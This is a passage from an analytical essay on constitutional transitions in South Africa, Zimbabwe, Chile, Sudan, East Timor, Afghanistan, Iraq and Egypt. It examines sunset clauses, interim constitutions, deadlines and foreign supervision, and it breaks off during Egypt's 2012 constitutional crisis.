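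The coalition was meant to last until 1999, and the final constitution did not cut it short. ICT Policy Africa's *Annexure B*, a copy of the transitional provisions, keeps the deputy presidents in office until 30 April 1999. But on 9 May 1996, the day after the assembly adopted its first version of the final text, de Klerk announced that his party would leave on 30 June. South African History Online records that the ANC had refused to extend the coalition beyond 1999. Deseret News' *National Party Pulls Out of Mandela's Government* reports that de Klerk also complained that his party's influence was declining and that the ANC behaved "as if they no longer need multiparty government".

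The departure makes sense given the end date. The National Party would have to fight the 1999 election as an opposition party, and each further year in the cabinet would make it share the blame for decisions it could not prevent. The interim constitution, the South African government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993), also made leaving easy, because if a party declined its posts, the others would divide them. In *Mandela Statement on NP's Withdrawal* (1996), President Mandela stressed that joining the cabinet had always been voluntary and said that government policy would not change.

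Events mostly bore out Slovo's judgement about the officials. No general attempted a coup, and Georg Meiring, the chief of the armed forces under apartheid, kept his post under Mandela. He retired early in 1998, after giving Mandela a report alleging a coup plot, which a judicial inquiry found baseless. By then the government could replace him without fearing the consequences.

### Zimbabwe: seven years for the seats, ten for the land

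Rhodesia's white minority had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule, and a guerrilla war followed. The two sides settled at Lancaster House in London in December 1979. Whites, about 3 percent of the population, received 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house, elected on a separate voters' roll. Only a unanimous vote of the house could abolish these seats in the first seven years or change the property clause in the first ten. That clause allowed the state to take farmland against the owner's will only if it was under-used, and required prompt payment in money the owner could send abroad. The guerrilla leaders, Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, nearly walked out over land, but agreed after Britain and the United States promised to help pay for the land.

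Walter thinks other provisions mattered more. Whites could keep dual citizenship with Britain, which gave them a way out. The guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops there until the new government took office. Mugabe had told an interviewer in 1977 that he would sooner let the white leader, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than let him keep the army.

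Mugabe won the 1980 election and kept the 20 seats reserved for whites for the full guaranteed term. In 1985, white voters gave 15 of them to Smith's party, and Mugabe angrily promised to abolish the reserved seats. Parliament abolished them in 1987, soon after the law allowed it, and the remaining members filled the vacancies with people chosen by the ruling party, eleven of them white. Whites lost little power, since 20 seats had never been enough to block ordinary legislation. Roughly half the white population had already emigrated.

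The property clause had larger effects. During the 1980s the government bought farms from willing sellers, and by the end of the decade it had resettled about 52,000 families against a target of 162,000. The clause expired in April 1990, and by the end of that year parliament had approved an amendment that let the state take any farmland for "fair" compensation and stopped courts from judging whether the amount was fair. Even so, mass seizures did not begin until 2000. Commercial farms earned much of the country's foreign currency, and Mugabe faced no serious rival. In February 2000 he lost a constitutional referendum to a new opposition movement that many white farmers supported. Within weeks ruling-party militants were occupying farms, and after a few years only a few hundred of about 4,500 white commercial farmers were left.

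The government's interests had therefore protected the farmers for ten years after the law stopped doing so. When those interests changed, the farmers had no legal defence, because Mugabe's government also forced out judges who ruled for them.

### Chile: senators without an end date

General Augusto Pinochet, who had seized power in Chile in 1973, wrote his guarantees into the 1980 constitution. It added nine appointed senators to the elected ones, including former commanders of the army, navy, air force and police. The appointed senators served eight-year terms, but their seats were permanent. Any president who had served six years would become a senator for life. Pinochet lost a plebiscite on his continued rule in 1988 and left the presidency in March 1990, but he remained head of the army until 1998.

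The centre-left coalition that succeeded him had won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but nine appointed senators brought the total to 47, so the coalition could not pass a law without votes from the right. Removing the appointed senators required a constitutional amendment, which they could help to block. Albertus and Menaldo add that an electoral system with two seats per district favoured right-wing parties.

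Chile's experience is hard to reconcile with the view that such provisions are worthless in themselves. Governments obeyed these rules for fifteen years without seriously trying to get around them. Albertus and Menaldo attribute this to the difficulty of assembling a coalition against the constitution, and to a new government's fear that breaking one rule would weaken the others on which its own authority rests. The army also made a show of force in May 1993, when soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace while prosecutors were investigating payments to Pinochet's son. Two years later the next president had the case closed. Because both law and force backed the guarantee, it is unclear whether either would have been enough alone.

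Chile's unelected Senate seats were abolished because they no longer helped the right, which had defended them. Elected presidents had begun to influence some of the appointments. Eduardo Frei, of the centre-left, became a senator for life in 2000, and Ricardo Lagos was due to become another in 2006. Pinochet, arrested in London in 1998 on a Spanish warrant, had given up his own seat in 2002. In 2005 the right agreed to a reform that abolished all unelected senators from March 2006 and let the president dismiss military commanders. Because the seats had no expiry date, reformers had to wait until their opponents had something to gain from abolishing them.

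### Sudan: a handover scheduled in advance

In South Africa, Zimbabwe and Chile, the old rulers handed over the government and then relied on promises, but in Sudan the civilians had to rely on a promise. The army removed the dictator Omar al-Bashir in April 2019 after months of protest, and in June security forces killed more than a hundred people at a sit-in in Khartoum. In August the generals and the protest leaders signed a constitutional document for a 39-month transition. A Sovereignty Council of five soldiers and six civilians would serve as collective head of state, chaired by a general for the first 21 months and by a civilian for the remaining 18. A civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, would lead the cabinet.

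The handover was due in May 2021. A peace agreement with several rebel groups in October 2020 restarted the transition period, and military and civilian leaders disagreed about the new date, though the civilians expected to take the chair in November 2021. On 25 October 2021 the chairman, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, arrested Hamdok and dissolved the council and the cabinet.

Forster (2020), in *Interim Governance Arrangements in Post-Conflict and Fragile Settings*, had described the danger in general terms the year before. Incumbents with an army get better terms in transitional deals because, unlike rebel militias, they face no pressure to disarm, and some interim rulers are not prepared to leave when their terms end. Nothing in the Sudanese document weakened the army between the signing and the handover.

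Fearon and Francois's model helps to explain the timing. In the model, a military that sees it is about to lose the power to stage a coup always tries one, because even a small chance of success is better than the nothing it expects otherwise. They apply this to Myanmar, where the generals seized power in February 2021 after the governing party's second landslide. A military can get the same warning from a date in a constitutional document. Losing the chair was probably not enough by itself to prompt a coup, since the soldiers would have kept their seats and their weapons. But it would have left civilians better placed to pursue the inquiry into the June killings, to send Bashir to the International Criminal Court, as the cabinet had agreed in August, and to take over the army's many companies. The document also barred council members from standing in the next election.

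The United States suspended 700 million dollars in aid when Hamdok fell, but this did not stop the generals. In the model, extra aid persuades outgoing rulers only if they can secure a share of it. Sudan's aid was going to a civilian government that also wanted control of the generals' businesses. In April 2023 the army and the paramilitary force that had joined it in the coup went to war with each other.

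### What protected each side afterwards

Outgoing rulers were safest after a guarantee expired if they had some other protection that their successors could not easily remove. White South Africans had a bill of rights that the ANC itself wanted and a court that black citizens also used, so attacking either would have hurt the government's own supporters. They also owned most of the country's businesses and land. Chile's right had large and lasting electoral support, as 44 percent of voters had backed Pinochet in 1988. White Zimbabweans could leave the country, which in many cases saved their lives and savings but not their farms.

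Amnesties can outlast the arrangements that produced them. South Africa's truth commission granted amnesty to individuals who confessed fully to political crimes, and those amnesties still stand. Chile's blanket amnesty of 1978 remained law, but from the late 1990s judges ruled that it did not cover the disappearance of people who were never found, and they convicted hundreds of former agents. Pinochet died in 2006 while under indictment. South Africa's amnesties may have held up better because victims received a public confession in return.

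An outgoing regime's successors are safe once they control the army. Mandela and Mugabe both gained control within a few years. Chile's elected presidents could not dismiss commanders at will until the 2005 reform, and Sudan's civilians never came close to controlling the army. Where soldiers keep their command, an end date on their privileges binds them only as long as it suits them. In Poland, reserved seats gave the communists power for only three months because they chose not to use force.

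### Whether such guarantees entrench old elites

Critics say that a few protected years are enough to make privilege permanent. Albertus and Menaldo describe how former rulers can use their early influence to shape electoral districts, finance parties and newspapers, and secure policies that keep wealth in their hands, all advantages that outlast the clause. They quote the South African writer Neville Alexander, who observed that the economy, the senior civil service and the judiciary had stayed substantially in the same hands as under apartheid. The left made this complaint from the start. In the 1994 paper *Sell-Out, or the Culminating Moment*, Cronin, a leading South African communist, quotes a student who saw in the talks "a continuous marginalisation of the masses".

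The usual reply to the critics is that a transition without guarantees was not on offer. Albertus and Menaldo's own data give this some support. They followed dictators who left office between 1875 and 2004 and found that those whose constitutions survived into democracy were much less likely to be severely punished, which gives other dictators a reason to leave. However, strong dictators may be better both at imposing constitutions and at avoiding prison. Albertus and Menaldo try to account for this statistically, using measures of state capacity and of how strong legislatures were before the transition, but a strong state could also affect punishment directly.

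The charge fits some guarantees much better than others. It is weak against South Africa's sunset clause, which gave the National Party two years in the cabinet without a veto. The permanent protection of property and the ANC's own economic policies did far more to shape the pattern of ownership. The charge is stronger against Chile's appointed senators, who blocked laws that an elected majority wanted, under an arrangement that had no end date. In Zimbabwe the clause delayed land reform during the decade when the government was popular and donors were willing to pay for reform. The later land seizures reduced farm output and ruined most of the farmers the clause had protected.

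## East Timor, Afghanistan and Iraq: transitional frameworks under foreign supervision

Between 1999 and 2005, foreigners supervised the first stage of constitution-making in East Timor, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United Nations governed East Timor directly and hosted the talks that gave Afghanistan an interim government. The United States ran the occupation of Iraq, where the UN had a smaller role. All three countries had a final constitution within three years of the start of supervision. East Timor's has lasted, but Afghanistan's collapsed in 2021. Iraq's passed over the objections of one of the country's three main communities, during an insurgency that soon became a civil war. These results are worse than might be expected from Walter's study of civil wars, which found that settlements lasted better with an outside guarantor.

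### East Timor: an assembly that became the parliament

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975 and occupied it for 24 years. In August 1999 nearly four in five voters chose independence in a ballot run by the UN. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the towns. According to ConstitutionNet, when the Indonesians left, nobody was running the administration and it was unclear what law applied.

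In October 1999 the Security Council created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) and gave it all legislative and executive power, including control of the courts. Its head, the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello, made law by signing regulations. He had to consult the East Timorese but did not have to follow their advice. No negotiated settlement limited his power, because Indonesia, the other side in the conflict, had withdrawn.

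One of these regulations, UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2001/2 on the Election of a Constituent Assembly* (2001), set the terms of the second stage. Voters would elect 88 members, 75 by nationwide proportional representation and one from each of the 13 districts. The assembly needed 60 votes to adopt a constitution and "should" do so within 90 days. It would become the first parliament of the independent country if the constitution said so, which let the members decide whether to stand for election again. UNTAET expected them to stay on. The transition calendar described by the East Timor Law Journal (2012) already included turning the assembly into a parliament.

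UNTAET's commissions held hearings in the districts for four weeks in June and July 2001, before the assembly was elected. The regulation asked assembly members only to give the commissions' reports "due consideration", and they worked mainly from a draft by Fretilin, the party that had led the resistance to Indonesia. Fretilin won 57 percent of the vote and 55 seats in the election on 30 August. The 60-vote threshold for adopting the constitution was meant to force a broad agreement, but Fretilin needed only five more votes, which smaller allied parties supplied.

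The assembly first met on 15 September, so its 90 days ran out in mid-December. In January 2002 the members voted to continue and approved a new date by 70 votes to one (UNTAET, *East Timor constitution to be approved on March 9*, 2002). Three weeks later they dropped that date because it was "too tight" (East Timor's Constituent Assembly, *Constituent Assembly Consultation schedule revised*, 2002). The public had about a week to comment on the draft. The main complaints included the lack of time and the separation of church and state in a mostly Catholic country (ICWA, 2015). The assembly adopted the constitution on 22 March by 72 votes to 14.

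At the end of January the members had also approved the article that made them the national legislature. UNTAET's *Assembly extends legislative powers, calls recess* (2002) records that Vieira de Mello proposed amending his own regulation so that the members could keep legislating until independence. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002, and its voters did not elect a new parliament until June 2007.

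Turning East Timor's constituent assembly into its first parliament saved a very poor country the cost of a second election within a year, and anyone who read the regulation that set up the assembly knew this was possible. But people who had voted for a body to write a constitution got a government for five years. Elster expects assemblies that double as parliaments to favour themselves, and this one did. It gave most executive power to the prime minister, Fretilin's Mari Alkatiri, and much less to the president. Xanana Gusmão, the former guerrilla commander who had broken with Fretilin years before, was widely expected to become president, and he won with 83 percent of the vote. The two men's rivalry worsened a crisis in 2006, which began with a dispute inside the army and drove about 150,000 people from their homes. Alkatiri resigned, and Fretilin's share of the vote fell to 29 percent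 in 2007. An earlier election might not have prevented the violence, but it would have tested Fretilin's support before the crisis.

International IDEA's *The Role of Constitution-Building Processes in Democratization* describes East Timor's constitution-making process as "a stage for the contest for power" rather than a means of resolving the conflict with Indonesia, which was already over. This helps explain why such a hurried process did limited harm. Fretilin's rivals lost the argument over the constitution but accepted it, and came to power under it five years later.

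### The Bonn Agreement and the 1964 constitution

In Afghanistan, the Northern Alliance, a coalition of mostly non-Pashtun militias, took Kabul from the Taliban in November 2001 with American air support. The war was still going on when the UN brought four Afghan groups to Bonn for talks: the Northern Alliance, supporters of the former king, Zahir Shah, and two exile groups. The UN did not invite the Taliban, whose support came mainly from the Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group. *From Violent Conflict to Elite Settlement* contrasts Cambodia's peace, which followed a stalemate, with Afghanistan's, which followed a military victory won with outside help. Few people in 2001 saw any need to negotiate with the defeated Taliban. The UN's chief mediator, Lakhdar Brahimi, later called their exclusion a mistake.

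The United Nations' *Agreement on Provisional Arrangements in Afghanistan* (2001), usually called the Bonn Agreement, relied on the loya jirga, a grand assembly that Afghan rulers had traditionally called to approve major decisions. It set out four steps:

1. An interim administration under Hamid Karzai, a Pashtun tribal leader, would take office on 22 December 2001.
2. An emergency loya jirga would choose a transitional government within six months.
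3. A constitutional loya jirga would meet within eighteen months of that government's formation to adopt a constitution.
4. Free elections would follow no later than two years after the first loya jirga met.

Under the 2001 Bonn Agreement, Afghanistan's 1964 constitution would apply until a new one was adopted, without its provisions on the king, the executive and the legislature. It was a sensible stopgap because it dated from before the wars and no armed faction had written it. But the omitted provisions included most of the rules on who held power. Karzai and his cabinet could make laws by decree, and the UN could monitor, advise and offer its "good offices" but could not compel anyone. Thier points out in *Big Tent, Small Tent* that the agreement set no clear penalties for breaking it. The Northern Alliance's strongest faction controlled Kabul and took the ministries of defence, the interior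 and foreign affairs.

The emergency loya jirga met in June 2002 and chose Karzai as head of state, after the former king, under American pressure, had announced he was not a candidate. Karzai then appointed a commission to draft the constitution. Six months later its members had split into two camps, each with its own draft, and a French adviser had written a third. A larger commission took over in April 2003 and collected 80,000 questionnaires from the public without showing anyone the draft. Its report on the answers came too late to influence the text.

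### A strong presidency

In September 2003 the commission sent Karzai a draft with a constitutional court and both a president and a prime minister, partly so that ethnic groups could share power. Karzai's cabinet and security advisers removed the prime minister and the court and published the result on 3 November, five weeks before the assembly opened. Karzai said he would not run for president under any other system.

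The 502 delegates began meeting in a large tent in Kabul in mid-December, days before the eighteen months expired. Most Pashtuns favoured a strong presidency, which they expected a Pashtun to win, while many Tajiks, Uzbeks and Hazaras wanted a parliamentary system. Supporters of a strong presidency argued that a country full of militias needed one clear authority, and that a president and prime minister from rival camps might fight each other. Opponents answered that putting so much power in one office would make people more willing to seize it by force. Both concerns were reasonable, but Thier thinks Karzai's foreign backers also found it convenient to deal with one man.

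The real bargaining took place in smaller tents nearby, where Brahimi and the American envoy, Zalmay Khalilzad, pressed the faction leaders to settle. The UN threatened to stop paying for the assembly if it did not finish. The chairman ignored the rules when it suited him, and refused to allow a vote on removing the word "Islamic" from the country's name although more than 150 delegates had signed the proposal. On 1 January 2004 nearly half the delegates boycotted the voting. Three days later, instead of holding a ballot, the chairman asked those in favour of the constitution to stand, and most did.

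The first draft of the permanent constitution was based on the interim 1964 text, and the final version kept its fully centralised state, in which Kabul appointed every provincial governor. In practice, regional commanders controlled much of the country. Karzai told the delegates that a later loya jirga could adopt a parliamentary system once there were proper political parties. After the disputed presidential election of 2014, the United States brokered a deal that created the post of chief executive for the losing candidate, an office the constitution did not provide for. Both candidates promised to hold a loya jirga within two years to consider making the chief executive a prime minister, but the loya jirga never met.

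In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops, after negotiations that excluded the Afghan government. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the president fled. That September the Taliban's acting justice minister announced that they would temporarily apply the 1964 constitution where it did not conflict with Islamic law, but they have ruled by decree.

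### Iraq: an interim constitution written under occupation

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led administration that governed Iraq after the 2003 invasion, first planned to choose the Iraqis who would write a permanent constitution. In *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, Morrow attributes this to a fear that elected drafters would be Islamists friendly to Iran. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the leading cleric of the Shia majority, ruled that only elected Iraqis could write the constitution. The CPA gave way and settled for an interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law (TAL) of 8 March 2004.

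The Iraqi Governing Council, whose members the CPA had appointed, signed the TAL. Lawyers drafted it in English under the direction of American officials, and very few Iraqis saw it before the signing. Morrow agrees with Arato that the only real bargaining was between the United States and the Kurdish parties, which had run their own region in the north since 1991.

By its own terms, the text reproduced in ICL's *Law of Administration for the State of Iraq for the Transitional Period* (2004) was the supreme law, and amending it required three-quarters of the National Assembly and a unanimous Presidency Council. Article 61 required an assembly elected by the end of January 2005 to finish a draft by 15 August, with a referendum by 15 October. The assembly could ask once, before 1 August, for six more months. If it missed the deadline without asking, or if voters rejected the draft, it would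 be dissolved. A new assembly, elected by 15 December, would have up to a year to write another draft.

Under Article 61(C), a majority of voters nationwide had to approve the draft permanent constitution, but it would still fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three of the eighteen provinces rejected it. The Kurdish parties had asked for this protection because they controlled exactly three provinces and expected the Arab majority to outvote them. By the summer of 2005 the Kurds had a leading role in writing the constitution, and the clause mattered most to the Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, who had dominated the state under Saddam Hussein.

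### The boycott and the deadline of 15 August

Most Sunni Arab leaders boycotted the January 2005 election. They objected to voting under occupation and to the American assault on the mainly Sunni city of Fallujah. Insurgents also threatened anyone who voted. UN experts had recommended treating the whole country as one constituency, partly because this was easy to organise. Each community's share of seats therefore depended on its turnout, and only 17 of the 275 members elected were Sunni Arabs. The Kurds, a community of about the same size, won 75 seats on their main list, and the main Shia alliance won 140, enough to pass a draft alone. When Iraq elected its next parliament in December 2005, using provincial constituencies, Sunni Arabs won 55 seats.

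The assembly tried to repair the damage by adding 15 unelected Sunni Arabs to its 55-member drafting committee. They attended their first meeting on 8 July, and gunmen murdered one of them on 19 July. On 8 August, a week before the deadline, the leaders of the Shia and Kurdish parties took over the negotiations. Khalilzad, who had moved from Kabul to become ambassador in Baghdad, attended most of their meetings, but the Sunni members were seldom invited.

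Most Iraqis close to the talks wanted more time. Humam Hamoudi, the Shia cleric who chaired the committee, told it on 31 July that he wanted to continue until mid-September. But American officials, including President George W. Bush, had been insisting on the 15 August deadline in public and in private, and the committee did not use its chance to get an extension. The assembly missed the deadline anyway. It voted itself another week, its speaker announced three more days, and members heard the text read out on 28 August. Morrow thinks the first vote may have been a lawful amendment of the TAL but finds no legal basis for the later delays. On a strict reading the assembly should have been dissolved, but the Americans did not insist on that.

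Dissolving Iraq's National Assembly would have delayed the transition less than the pressure to finish the draft constitution implied, because Article 61 of the Transitional Administrative Law required an election by 15 December 2005 whether the draft succeeded or failed. Sunni Arabs would have had a second chance to win seats, and the new assembly could have spent 2006 on another draft. The Shia and Kurdish parties had reason to avoid dissolution because they expected to have fewer seats in the next assembly.

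### The referendum and the promised review

Iraq's draft constitution created a weak central government and let provinces form regions with wide powers. Sunni Arabs feared that a Shia region in the south and the Kurdish region in the north would take control of the country's oil and leave them without any. None of the Sunni Arab representatives on the drafting committee endorsed the draft.

Shortly before the referendum, the assembly decided that "voters" in the veto clause meant everyone registered, although it counted only people who cast a ballot when calculating the national majority. In Anbar, where fewer than half of registered voters took part, even a unanimous no would not have met the veto threshold under this definition. The UN objected, and the assembly reversed the decision within days. This was the clearest case in Iraq of outsiders defending a rule.

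The vote took place on 15 October 2005. By the electoral commission's final count, 79 percent voted yes nationwide, but the provinces differed sharply:

| Province | Share voting no |
|---|---|
| Anbar | 97 percent |
| Salahaddin | 82 percent |
| Nineveh | 55 percent |
| Diyala | 49 percent |
| Kirkuk | 37 percent |
| Baghdad | 22 percent |
| Nine southern provinces | 1 to 5 percent each |
| Three Kurdish provinces | about 1 percent each |

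More than two-thirds of voters in two provinces rejected the constitution, but the "no" vote in Nineveh fell short of two-thirds, so the constitution took effect. Sunni leaders alleged fraud in Nineveh, but the electoral commission upheld the count.

Three days before the vote, the parties agreed that the next parliament would appoint a committee to propose amendments within four months. The Iraqi Islamic Party, one of the largest Sunni groups, then told its supporters to vote yes. This may have affected the result, though nobody can say whether it decided the vote in Nineveh. The agreement offered Sunni Arabs little, because any amendment had to pass another referendum with the same veto for three provinces. They had failed to block the constitution with that veto, and the Kurds could now use it to protect their gains. Morrow made recommendations for the review in the hope of a viable, if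 weak, Iraqi state, but the parties had agreed on nothing by October 2009, and the constitution has never been amended.

### Deadlines and absent parties

| | East Timor | Afghanistan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 90 days from the first sitting | 18 months to convene the second loya jirga | About six months after the election |
| What happened | About six months, after repeated extensions | Convened with days to spare | Finished 13 days late, without a valid extension |
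| Missing or outvoted | Smaller parties, unable to block Fretilin | The Taliban | Most Sunni Arabs |
| What outsiders insisted on | The election and the voting threshold | An early agreement and a strong president | The August date |

UNTAET let the East Timorese exceed the 90-day limit it had set itself. In Afghanistan and Iraq the United States treated speed as a goal, which Morrow and Thier both link to Washington's wish for visible progress and a way out. Even in Afghanistan, foreign governments were flexible when a delay suited them. Elections were due by June 2004, but the presidential election took place that October and the parliamentary election in September 2005, and nobody was penalized.

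More time would probably have helped most in Iraq. Morrow found that many Sunni Arabs opposed federalism because they took it to mean the break-up of the country, and that some of their negotiators were privately open to versions of it. In a July 2005 survey, hardly any Sunni Arab respondents thought federalism would protect minorities. Morrow concedes that the two sides might have remained too far apart however long they talked. Later events partly support his findings. In 2011 the councils of Salahaddin and Diyala asked to become regions under the constitution that Salahaddin's voters had rejected. But the insurgency was already severe before the drafting began, so a better process might have reduced the violence without preventing the civil war.

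In Afghanistan, more time would have improved the drafting and consultation but would not have brought in the Taliban, because the governments in charge did not want them there. A longer timetable can help a group that is willing to negotiate but not yet organised, but a group that the sponsors have excluded can take part only if they invite it.

### The case for supervision and the case against it

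The best argument for foreign supervision is that local parties could not have managed without it. Afghan factions had signed several peace agreements in the 1990s and broken them almost at once. Thier, who is critical of the process, accepts that Brahimi and Khalilzad were essential to the compromises of 2004. The Bonn Agreement also brought an international force to Kabul, so that politicians could meet there without depending entirely on the Northern Alliance's soldiers.

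A published timetable also commits foreign supervisors to leave. UNTAET handed over power on the date the East Timorese assembly had asked for, and the CPA dissolved itself in June 2004, two days early. Without a date, supervisors can always find a reason to stay, and the people they govern cannot vote them out.

Sołtan, in *Constitution Making at the Edges of Constitutional Order*, draws on his experience in East Timor and Iraq to defend the staged approach. He regards a constitution as a set of commitments that become serious over time, and calls the TAL an interim text "of doubtful legitimacy, but quite workable". When the talks of 2005 became frustrating, a Kurdish minister called it "our pal the TAL". Morrow is more critical, noting that none of its substantive provisions was in operation by the end of 2004. Both can be right, because the TAL worked as a schedule for an election and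 a referendum but did not govern the country. Kurdish forces stayed outside Baghdad's command, and the TAL's guarantees of rights were not put into practice.

Critics say that haste and foreign control leave people with a constitution they do not regard as their own. In *East Timor's Constitutional Passage to Independence*, Aucoin and Brandt fault the country's process for focusing mainly on producing a text and treating participation and national ownership as secondary. Thier writes that Afghanistan's constitution was "borne of haste" and that visible foreign pressure made Karzai's power seem to come from Washington.

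In Iraq, the charge of foreign control is more accurate for the constitution's timetable than for its content. The Americans wanted a strong central government and federal control of oil, but Kurdish and Shia leaders agreed to neither. In West Germany, the Allies had secured most of the content they wanted while letting the Germans change the procedure. The American approach was worse, because the deadline mattered far less to Iraq's future than the absence of Sunni Arabs from the process.

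Saunders, in *Constitution-Making as a Technique of International Law*, argues that even the usual remedy, "local ownership", is too narrow, because international bodies take it to mean including more people in the political process and leave out economic questions. Iraq's Transitional Administrative Law gives her argument some support. It kept all the Coalition Provisional Authority's orders in force, including one that opened most of the economy outside oil to full foreign ownership, until Iraqis passed legislation to replace them. An elected parliament could repeal the orders, but it would start from economic rules the occupiers had chosen. Saunders also observes that constitution-making under occupation or direct international administration has become less common since about 2010. The UN still advises on constitutions, but the country's own politicians or generals now usually call the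 elections and set the deadlines.

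## Egypt and Tunisia: whether to hold elections or write the constitution first

Protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, in January 2011, and Egypt's, Hosni Mubarak, four weeks later. No foreign supervisor set a timetable for either country, so each country's own politicians and generals decided what came next. Egyptians elected a parliament and a president before anyone had written a new constitution, and went through two constitutions and a military coup in three years. Tunisians negotiated an election law and elected an assembly, which adopted a constitution in 2014 with the support of almost every member. President Kais Saied replaced it in 2022.

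### The case for each order

If elections come first, as they also did in Libya's 2011 timetable, the drafters have a mandate from the voters, but the winners may write rules to suit themselves. If the constitution comes first, parties that expect to lose can obtain guarantees before the vote. But nobody has elected the drafters, and an unelected government stays in power while they work.

*Egypt Again* (Arato 2012) discusses a remark by the South African judge Albie Sachs that both sides in this dispute are right. Arato thinks their fears are justified but they are wrong about the remedy, and he prefers a negotiated interim constitution like South Africa's.

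Other countries offer no simple rule. In *Interactions between Elections and Constitution-Building Processes in Fragile and Conflict-affected States*, Underwood, Bisarya and Zulueta-Fülscher (2018) report on a workshop that International IDEA helped to organise in Edinburgh. The cases studied there combined elections, interim constitutions, final constitutions and referendums in so many ways that patterns were difficult, if not impossible, to find. They conclude, however, that elections after a conflict need an underlying agreement between the main political forces, which may build up gradually. An election can also damage such an agreement by producing a majority that does not feel bound by it.

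### Egypt's referendum and the army's declaration

The Supreme Council of the Armed Forces (SCAF), a committee of generals, took power when Mubarak fell and suspended the 1971 constitution two days later. It asked a small group of legal experts to propose amendments. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist organisation and the country's best organised opposition, was the only political movement with a member in the group. According to *Drafting Egypt's Constitution* (Moustafa, 2012), the group met in private for ten days and produced nine amendments, and Egyptians voted on them two weeks later, on 19 March 2011. Under the amendments, the next parliament would choose 100 people to write a new constitution.

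The Brotherhood and remnants of Mubarak's party campaigned for a yes vote, and analysts quoted in Daily News Egypt's *77 pct vote yes on referendum* expected both to gain most from an early election. Many other supporters wanted the army out of politics quickly, or feared that a completely new constitution would drop the clause on Islamic law. Most other parties and youth groups urged a no vote, partly because new parties would have little time to organise. The amendments passed with 77 percent of the vote.

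Eleven days later the SCAF issued a Constitutional Declaration of 63 articles, which replaced the 1971 constitution that voters had just agreed to amend. Most of the articles had not been on the ballot, and the generals reworded some of those that had. The text voters approved had said that the president would call on parliament to choose the drafters, which implied that Egypt would elect a president first. Under the Declaration, the SCAF would call on parliament instead, so that the generals could start the drafting while they still ruled.

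Egypt now had an interim constitution by Zulueta-Fülscher's tests, but its makers had not negotiated it with anyone, and they later amended it on their own authority.

### The "constitution first" campaign

In June 2011 Egyptian liberals and leftists tried to have the constitution written before elections were held. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Egypt* (2011), 36 groups backed a petition that aimed for 15 million signatures. They argued that it made little sense to elect two houses of parliament and a president if a new constitution might require fresh elections within a year. They also feared that the Brotherhood's Freedom and Justice Party would win and dominate the drafting.

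The party replied that only an elected parliament could legitimately choose the drafters, and that three-quarters of voters had already approved the order of steps. Its secretary general, Muhammad Saad Katatny, warned that the generals might come to like governing more the longer they did it. Both sides' fears came true over the next two years.

In a statement included in Social Watch's *Egypt* (2011), a group of Egyptian human rights organisations cited Tunisia as an example of a country that was putting the constitution first. Tunisia was about to hold an election, but for an assembly whose main task was to write the constitution. Elections for a regular parliament and president would follow under the new rules. A directly elected constituent assembly might have met most of the objections in Egypt too, but the March amendments had left the choice of drafters to parliament.

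The campaigners suspended their petition in early July to join a mass protest. The generals kept the plan to hold elections before writing the constitution, but postponed the parliamentary election from September to late November.

### The Selmi document

Many Egyptian liberals could not get the constitution written before the elections, so they wanted to settle some of its principles before the vote, as South Africa had done. The deputy prime minister, Ali al-Selmi, circulated drafts of these principles through the summer. ConstitutionNet's *Declaration of the Fundamental Principles of the New Egyptian State* (2011) records that the government had produced more than two dozen drafts by 1 November, when it presented the latest to about 500 activists at a closed meeting.

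The draft promised a "civil state" and a list of rights, as the liberals had asked, but it also protected the army. Sayigh (2011) thinks in *The Specter of “Protected Democracy” in Egypt* that the drafters almost certainly consulted the SCAF directly. The armed forces would be the "protector of constitutional legitimacy", and only the SCAF could discuss the details of the defence budget, which would appear as a single line in the state budget. Laws about the armed forces would need the SCAF's approval.

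The generals would also have had power over the drafting. Parliament would have named only 20 of the 100 drafters. Professional and social organisations, many of them subservient to the government, would have nominated 160 people, and an unnamed authority would have picked the other 80 drafters from among them. The SCAF could have objected to passages it thought contrary to earlier constitutions, including its own Declaration, and if the drafters rejected an objection, the Supreme Constitutional Court would have decided. If the drafters had not produced a draft within six months, the SCAF could have replaced them.

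South Africa's principles came out of talks among many parties and benefited several of them. In Egypt, the army did the most to limit the future assembly. Most liberals and leftists rejected the document because they thought it conceded too much in return for their rights, while the Brotherhood objected to any limits on an elected parliament. Huge protests followed between 19 and 24 November, and Sayigh puts the death toll at 43. The government backed away from the document and brought the presidential election forward from April 2013 to June 2012. The episode also made it harder for anyone else to propose principles, because the idea now looked like cover for the generals.

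### A dissolved parliament and a rushed constitution

The Freedom and Justice Party won 43 percent of the seats in the lower house, and Islamist parties together held nearly 75 percent. Even before the voting had finished, one general announced that the cabinet and a new advisory council would have to approve the drafters, and another withdrew the announcement days later. Parliament chose the drafters itself and filled the assembly mainly with Islamists, but the courts then intervened. Al-Ali, Roberts and Toh, in *The Egyptian Constitutional Declaration Dated 17 June 2012*, give the sequence:

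1. On 10 April 2012 an administrative court dissolved the constituent assembly because it included members of parliament.
2. On 7 June parliament chose a second assembly.
3. On 14 June the Supreme Constitutional Court ruled that the law under which Egyptians had elected parliament was unconstitutional, and parliament's dissolution followed the next day.
4. On 17 June the SCAF amended its Declaration to take over the power to legislate. It also brought back many of the Selmi document's provisions on the army and the drafting.

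The Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, had just won the presidency, and he took office on 30 June with no parliament and no constitution to define his powers. In August he cancelled the June amendments, retired the two most senior generals and took legislative power himself. The second assembly kept working while the Supreme Constitutional Court considered whether to dissolve it too. In November Morsi decreed that no court could dissolve the assembly or overturn his own decisions.

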